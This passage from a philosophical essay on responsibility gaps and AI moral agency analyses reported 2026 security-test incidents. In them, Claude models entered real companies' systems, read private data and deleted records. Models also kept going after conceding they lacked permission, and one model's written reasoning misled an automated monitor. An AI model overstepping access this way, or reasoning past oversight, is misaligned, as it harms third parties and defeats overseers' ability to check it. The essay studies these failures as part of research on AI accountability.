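People may also respond to a responsibility gap by blaming someone who doesn't deserve it. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for operators in this position. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

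Shutting off the pumps may well have been critical. A local journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators hadn't intervened. If so, their action has the full degree of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's formula. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, the operators may have a degree of 0, because on the evidence they had, leaving the pumps on looked more dangerous than shutting them off. Elish also points to managers, who had ignored repeated trouble with the filter that clogged that night, and to engineers, who had designed a control room in which operators could hardly tell what was happening.

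### Is there a gap at all?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any such gap. His view depends on treating responsibility as several practices rather than one. If a lift keeps stranding people, we can ask its makers for an explanation and change how it behaves, even if nobody is to blame. So when one kind of response doesn't fit, we have good reason to look for another. But a victim who wants to know who wronged them may not be satisfied with a different kind of response.

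Kiener (2025) argues that the problem is too many responsible people, not too few. This fits Three Mile Island and the overdose case, where the manager, the engineers and perhaps the nurse all bear some responsibility. The argument is less convincing for a weapon that everyone tested and used with care.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps and thinks we should sometimes welcome them. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. A doctor who has to choose may feel guilty for years, even if there was no right answer, so it might be kinder to let a program decide. But somebody would have to choose the program's rules, and if those rules favour younger patients, the families of older ones can fairly ask who chose them.

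In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of this disagreement to an older dispute, not specific to machines, about the importance of reactive attitudes such as resentment. Someone who thinks that responsibility exists to prevent future harm will be satisfied once people have found and repaired the fault, but a follower of Strawson will think that resentment needs a target and may not find one.

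### Complete networks of people

Public offices have long had to decide who is responsible for the work of a large organisation. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that these offices can adopt AI without creating gaps in responsibility, provided that people remain responsible for everything the office does. They use the term "ethics sink" for a gap that stays hidden because people wrongly treat something, such as a program, as a moral agent. In their view, ethics sinks result from bad design and are not inevitable.

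Wiener complained about organisations that use people as cogs. Schmitz and Bryson see more of a bargain, in which officials accept limits on what they may decide and in return carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. The arrangement is fair only if someone higher up answers for the rules, and in a democracy the chain of responsibility should end with elected politicians.

Schmitz and Bryson think AI can't take a place in this chain because penalties don't reliably deter it. People care about their jobs, their freedom and their limited time, and nobody can simply switch those concerns off. Engineers can build a program that responds to penalties, but its operators can remove that response or erase the program's memory. Floridi and Sanders suggested censuring harmful programs by modifying or deleting them. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this doesn't hold the programs responsible,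 just as swatting a fly doesn't hold the fly responsible.

This is a functional argument for keeping responsibility with humans. Schmitz and Bryson assume that accountability exists to maintain or improve society, and they exclude machines because machines can't play their part in that, so they don't need to settle whether a program is conscious. But the argument has the same weakness as Smart's theory, which could not explain why the nurse on her last shift is still to blame. People are easier to govern when they respond to penalties, but that doesn't seem to be what makes them blameworthy.

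Schmitz and Bryson's practical advice doesn't depend on that argument. They want clear and just lines of accountability that lead to people who have both something to lose and real room to decide. Someone in a moral crumple zone has something to lose but no real room to decide. By this standard, a hospital can't make a nurse answerable for the pumps if all she can do is press "confirm" three hundred times a shift.

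They also want people to be able to check that a system works, which needn't require understanding its inner workings. For example, if a program highlights the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether it is right. They think such checks are always possible in a bureaucracy, but they may not be possible elsewhere. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples and is meant for remote areas with no experienced pathologist. Nobody there can check its diagnoses. Experts could first test it on samples with known diagnoses and then answer for the decision to use it, but not for each result.

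Schmitz and Bryson would bring in AI only where it harms neither an office's faithfulness to the law nor its long-term stability. One danger is that a single program may repeat the same mistake in every case, whereas officials with different moral outlooks notice different problems and correct one another.

### What an assigned role can do

Suppose the hospital appoints a pump safety officer with the time to read every recall letter and the authority to withdraw any pump. Before her appointment, the manager who left the letter unopened might have said that reading it was nobody's job. Reading these letters is now her job, and if she ignores one, she is to blame for that and perhaps for the overdose that follows. Creating a role can therefore prevent a responsibility gap by giving someone a duty before anything goes wrong, but it can't fill a gap afterwards, because an officer appointed on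 Tuesday isn't to blame for an overdose on Monday.

If she does her job well and a pump still fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, her role remains useful. The patient knows whom to ask, and she can find out what happened, explain it to him, withdraw the other pumps and apologise on the hospital's behalf. The law can make sure he is compensated, for instance through joint and several liability. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this American legal rule with two children who break a $100 bottle with their rocks. If one child has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from the other.

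None of this means the officer wronged the patient. If the hospital disciplined her anyway, so that someone was punished for the overdose, it would make her a moral crumple zone. She accepted the job of answering questions about the pumps, and she may even have agreed to resign if one ever harmed a patient, but agreeing to take the blame doesn't make her guilty.

The hospital could also give a program part of her job. The program might read recall letters faster than she does and never leave one unopened. If it misread a letter, the hospital could correct the program, and whoever relied on it without testing it might be at fault. The program would have role responsibility in the sense that it had the task. But the patient's complaint would still have to go to someone who could understand it, and giving the program the task doesn't make it able to understand a complaint.

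## Do present AI systems meet functional criteria for moral agency?

A hospital could now give the pump safety officer's job to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Unlike the pump, it could discuss a patient's complaint, explain a decision and apologise. With access to other software, it can also work as an agent, choosing its own steps in a task that lasts for hours. Experiments can partly show whether such a system has the capacities behind moral agency or only produces the words that usually go with them.

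### Ten criteria for language models

Older tests for artificial moral agents usually looked for explicit rules that people could inspect. Nobody can read such rules off the billions of numbers inside a language model, so Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, proposes to judge models by whether they reliably behave as a human moral agent would. He assumes that no language model actually is a moral agent, and he sets aside the question of who is responsible for what it does. His ten criteria are:

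- Moral concordance: the model's conduct stays within the range that people could defend morally.
- Context sensitivity: it adjusts to the morally relevant details of a situation.
- Normative integrity: it keeps to a defined set of values across situations and resists biases in its training data.
- Metaethical awareness: it acknowledges reasonable disagreement and the limits of its knowledge.
- Systemic resilience: it keeps behaving acceptably under attack, unexpected inputs or stress.
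- Trustworthiness: its record on the other criteria justifies relying on it.
- Corrigibility: people can reliably correct or retrain it.
- Partial transparency: it gives people useful insight into its decisions, even if its inner workings stay obscure.
- Functional autonomy: it can do morally weighty work without constant supervision and still keep to its ethical aims.
- Moral imagination: it finds sound responses to new dilemmas and can criticise bad norms.

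Brophy applies these criteria to an imaginary driverless bus run by a language model. The bus needs context sensitivity because no fixed rule could determine how long it should wait for a wheelchair user at a busy junction in the snow. He illustrates moral imagination with *Huckleberry Finn*. A model trained on texts from before the American Civil War might condemn Huck for helping Jim escape from slavery, and Brophy would want it to look beyond the views in those texts.

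He also put the bus cases to ChatGPT-4o and thought it handled them impressively. But the model was only describing what a bus should do, and a person can give excellent answers in an ethics exam and still behave badly.

### Do models follow the reasons or the wording?

Fischer and Ravizza require an agent's responses to follow reasons in a coherent pattern. One way to look for such a pattern in a language model is to change morally irrelevant details and see whether its answers stay the same.

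*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 cases from four areas of social life. The models had to name the morally relevant features of each case before and after three kinds of irrelevant change. The changes often altered how many features a model named, but the content of its answers stayed stable. This is encouraging, though the paper warns that such tests are better at detecting failure than at confirming success. A model could give stable answers by naming "harm" and "honesty" in every case, whether or not they were relevant.

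Verdicts seem less stable than lists of features. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the moral conflict in each story the same while varying how the story was told and how the researchers asked for a judgement. Superficial noise had fairly little effect on the four models tested, but their verdicts were highly sensitive to point of view. A model might excuse the nurse who says "I pressed confirm" and condemn her when someone else tells the same story. Changes in how the researchers asked, such as whether the model had to choose from fixed labels, caused the most reversals and sometimes decided whether the narrator got the blame. A listener may have good reason to distrust a first-person account, but the format of the question is not a good reason to change a verdict.

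People are not perfectly stable either. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, although critics dispute some research of this kind. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that human verdicts also shift with emotional vividness and with how directly someone causes a harm. If moral agency required perfect stability, nobody would be a moral agent. The same paper reports a more serious problem. In earlier research, models failed to apply rules flexibly in new contexts, which is the ability that separated the nurse from the pump.

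A model's judgements may also have little effect on its decisions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models and people about patients who drank, smoked, took drugs or ate badly. The models and people agreed almost completely on how responsible the patients were for this behaviour, and models built to reason at length also matched people on responsibility for the resulting disease. But the models did not act on these judgements in healthcare decisions, so researchers can't infer what a model will do from its judgements of responsibility. This gap need not be a moral failure, since many doctors think a smoker deserves the same treatment as anyone else.

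### A judgement of recklessness

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that four of its models had entered the systems of real organisations during security tests. In each test, a model had to find information hidden on a fictional target's machines. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it available. They also did not specify which systems were off limits. The models read private data, and one deleted records.

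Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that verdict. It faulted the models for recklessness, meaning a tendency to continue a task even when this could cause harm, and for interpreting evidence in whatever way favoured continuing. It also called one model's assessment of its situation "negligent".

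The researchers restarted models from chosen moments in the record, changed the evidence, and counted how often the models went ahead. Fischer and Ravizza also keep the mechanism the same and vary the reasons, but they can only imagine the results for people. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

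| What the researchers added | Replays in which the model engaged the company's systems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real and years old | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Proof that the company was real made little difference, because the model already accepted that it was. Raising the issue of permission made a large difference, and most of the remaining 23 per cent of replays involved only reading. Unprompted, the model questioned its permission in just 1.5 per cent of replays. When the researchers asked who had authorised it to enter a real company's systems, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted. In this it resembles the new nurse who still needs other people to point out her carelessness. The comparison may be too generous to the model, because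 the question was leading and Anthropic found that phrasing affected the answers.

Claude Mythos 5 responded less well. At one decision point, its written reasoning mentioned that the systems might be real in about 11 per cent of replays, rising to about 88 per cent when the signs that they were real were stronger. It went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays in both cases. When told outright that it had reached the public internet, it stopped using the same route, but in 22 per cent of replays it then looked for a simulated alternative.

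For reactivity, Fischer and Ravizza require only that an agent react to one sufficient reason, so Mythos 5 may satisfy that part of their account. Its receptivity to moral reasons looks much weaker. Someone who grasps why it matters that strangers may get hurt doesn't wait for certainty before stopping. The model also stopped in 90 per cent of replays when a reminder to leave other systems alone was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three steps earlier, even though the reason for leaving other people's systems alone was just as good in both cases.

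Good conduct can also mislead observers, because a single instance doesn't show that a system reliably behaves that way. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured when an unreleased research model recognised a real company and stopped unprompted. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts.

### What "reckless" asks of a model

In criminal law, roughly, a reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk she should have noticed. Anthropic's definition of recklessness holds a model to a standard of conduct, whether or not the model knows of the risk. The model must weigh signs of harm fairly, check that it has permission, and give up a task it can't complete within limits.

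The researchers looked for signs that Mythos 5 knew it was acting wrongly. Separate copies of the model, given its evidence one piece at a time, judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised this in its reasoning only about 1 per cent of the time. It could evidently tell when evidence came from real systems, so "negligent" is a reasonable word for its conduct. It also admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when the researchers described a question as private, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. But Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and its analyses of the model's internal states were only weakly suggestive.

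The charge of recklessness can hold even if it is unclear what the model knew. That makes the model accountable in Floridi's sense, but nobody asked it to show remorse. Much of the correction also went to its successors, whereas a manager who tells a nurse that she was reckless hopes that this nurse will change. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, while two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The newer models did so only when they correctly took the situation to be simulated.

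### The ten criteria after the incidents

Brophy sets no passing thresholds, so the judgments below are approximate. They are based on models that researchers had tested by September 2026. The failures come mainly from Claude models running without the safeguards Anthropic adds for ordinary users.

| Criterion | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Partly met | Judgements of patients close to people's; harmful conduct in the incidents |
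| Context sensitivity | Partly met | Stable moral features, but verdicts that shift with point of view and question format |
| Normative integrity | Failed | A reminder lost much of its effect within three steps |
| Metaethical awareness | Not tested | None |
| Systemic resilience | Failed under stress; attacks not tested | Harmful conduct when a task became impossible |
| Trustworthiness | Failed for unsupervised work | The other failures |
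| Corrigibility | Partly met | Extra training reduced biased reasoning but did not end it |
| Partial transparency | Partly met | Readable reasoning that sometimes misled overseers |
| Functional autonomy | Failed | At least ten hours of independent work in each run, without keeping to ethical limits |
| Moral imagination | Not tested | None |

For partial transparency, Brophy accepts what he calls "sound confabulation", a good justification that a model produces after a decision, even if it isn't what led to the decision. He points out that people often explain themselves this way. But a persuasive explanation can hide the problem it should reveal. Anthropic ran an automated monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Brophy could answer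 that the reasoning wasn't sound, but the monitor couldn't have detected that from the reasoning alone.

The incidents also weaken the evidence from hypothetical bus scenarios. When asked whether it would continue if it were certain its target was real, the research model said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those cases it then carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it did.

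### Free will and an ethics of its own

Frank Martela makes a bolder claim than Brophy. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he argues that agents built on language models already meet List's three conditions: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. His examples are Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's drones. In his view, understanding and predicting such agents requires us to assume that they have free will.

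The Opus 4.7 replays support List's account better than a fictional drone can. The model had a goal and could have stopped, and changing what it read about permission changed what it did, which is the kind of difference List looks for in causal control. Mythos 5 is a harder case. Its stated view of whether the systems were real shifted without any clear effect on its conduct, so that view can't have controlled its conduct. A drive to finish the task may have. Goals and beliefs can still explain what the model did, but researchers had to find the controlling state by experiment because the model's own account was unreliable.

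Present agents therefore plausibly meet List's conditions, at least while working on tasks like these. List avoids Martela's term "functional free will" because it might suggest a lesser kind of freedom. But they agree that free will is not sufficient for moral responsibility, and Martela says that AI has no moral compass unless someone programs one into it.

Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that an AI would need three functionally defined capacities before it made sense to say that it had its own ethics rather than its designers'. Moral reasoning means working out which principles to follow as well as applying them. Moral intentionality means aiming to do right because of those principles. Moral reflection means revising the principles after finding that they conflict.

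Lu supports this by comparing two game-playing programs. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching huge numbers of positions and scoring them using human-designed methods, and few observers credited it with insight. AlphaGo found new strategies in Go, which professionals then studied and adopted. If an AI's moral judgements were similarly original and people learned from them, Lu thinks the best explanation might be that it had its own ethics. One weakness of the comparison is that players can test a surprising Go move by whether it helps win the game, but no similar test would show whether an original moral judgement, such as that a patient's consent expires at midnight, was right.

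Lu argues that current language models fail the first condition because they only predict the next piece of text and cannot derive their own principles. But Lu also allows that AlphaGo has insight, even though it only calculates its chances of winning. By the same standard, a description of a language model's basic operation can't rule out moral reasoning. It would be fairer to call moral reasoning and moral intentionality untested in these models.

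Some evidence bears on reflection. When questioners accused the research model of bias, it conceded at least part of the charge every time, and in 28 per cent of its answers it also revised its conclusion about whether its surroundings were real. But that was a factual conclusion revised under pressure, and Lu requires a system to revise its own moral principles, which the research model has not shown it can do. Even a system with all three capacities might not be responsible for its acts, because Lu leaves open whether responsibility also requires consciousness or a body.

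### Assessed by norms without making commitments

*Asymmetric Communication* argues that a language model does not commit itself to the truth of the sentences it produces. When a nurse tells a patient "I checked the rate", she does make that commitment. He can ask how she knows, and if she is lying, her colleagues may stop trusting her. On this view, when a model produces the same sentence, only people enforce the standard of correctness and answer for the result, and the sentence has no standing until somebody relies on it. Making the model more capable wouldn't change this, because making a commitment requires a position among others who can challenge and sanction one another. Tests of ability can't show whether a model has such a position.

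*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) similarly concludes that people can evaluate a model's output by moral norms, although the model is not a fit subject of moral responsibility. A language model typically produces text by drawing each piece at random from a weighted set of options. List would reply that this low-level description doesn't settle whether the system as a whole makes choices, just as a description of a nurse's neurons doesn't settle whether the nurse does.

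The argument from commitments is harder to answer, and it fits the incidents well. Anthropic's researchers set the standard, applied it and published their judgment. They also challenged the models and asked for reasons, and some of the models conceded. This looks a little like holding one another to account, except that the models had nothing to lose by being wrong.

*Asymmetric Communication* leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a position of this kind. Presumably this would make sense only for a system that could understand a challenge and change its conduct for the right reasons. If ability were irrelevant, a hospital could give such a position to an infusion pump. Functional tests would help identify systems with these abilities, and passing them would be grounds for admitting a system to the practice, even if passing didn't itself make the system a member.

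### Who answered for the harm

Anthropic answered for the incidents by notifying the affected organisations and working with those it could reach to repair the damage. The evaluation company Irregular had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet accessible from them. Anthropic nevertheless said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", accepting the job of putting things right without admitting sole fault. It also arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, to investigate.

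An earlier human decision was partly at fault. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. It released the other version, which employees found much more usable and did only slightly worse on safety tests. Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake caused by imperfect information, though it could not find a single root cause of the model's biased reasoning.

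Members of the public might have divided the blame differently. In one study from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), 159 participants each read one of three versions of a story about an AI that made money for its user by stealing from bank accounts. They rated the AI and the user separately for blame, from 0 to 100.

| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
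|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI the method | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

Once the AI chose the method, letting it choose the goal as well made almost no difference. The security tests resemble the middle version, since people set the goal and left the method open. In another study that swapped the roles, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both had done the same thing. When the story included the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause and gave lower causal ratings to the user, but not to the AI.

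People can rate an AI as blameworthy on a scale without thinking it is a moral agent, and they seem more reluctant to blame it when the question is a legal one. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught 199 Americans the legal idea of fault and asked each to act as a juror in two cases. Only 36 per cent assigned any fault to the AI. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that ran the system.

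In between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues counted, some of the AI's share of the fault moved to the victim or the user rather than to the company. Suppose a company's chatbot writes a dangerous diet, a trainer gives it to a client, and the client is harmed. A juror first assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the company, 30 to the chatbot and 10 to the trainer. When she learns that the chatbot can't be at fault, she moves 25 of its points to the trainer and the other 5 to the client.

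If the client's own fault only reduces her award, she can now claim $95,000 instead of $100,000. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, she gets nothing. Even under the first rule, she can collect only $60,000 if each defendant owes just its own share and the trainer has no money. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly liable, which would let the client recover the whole $95,000 from the company, including the trainer's share. She would still bear the loss from the blame that shifted to her.
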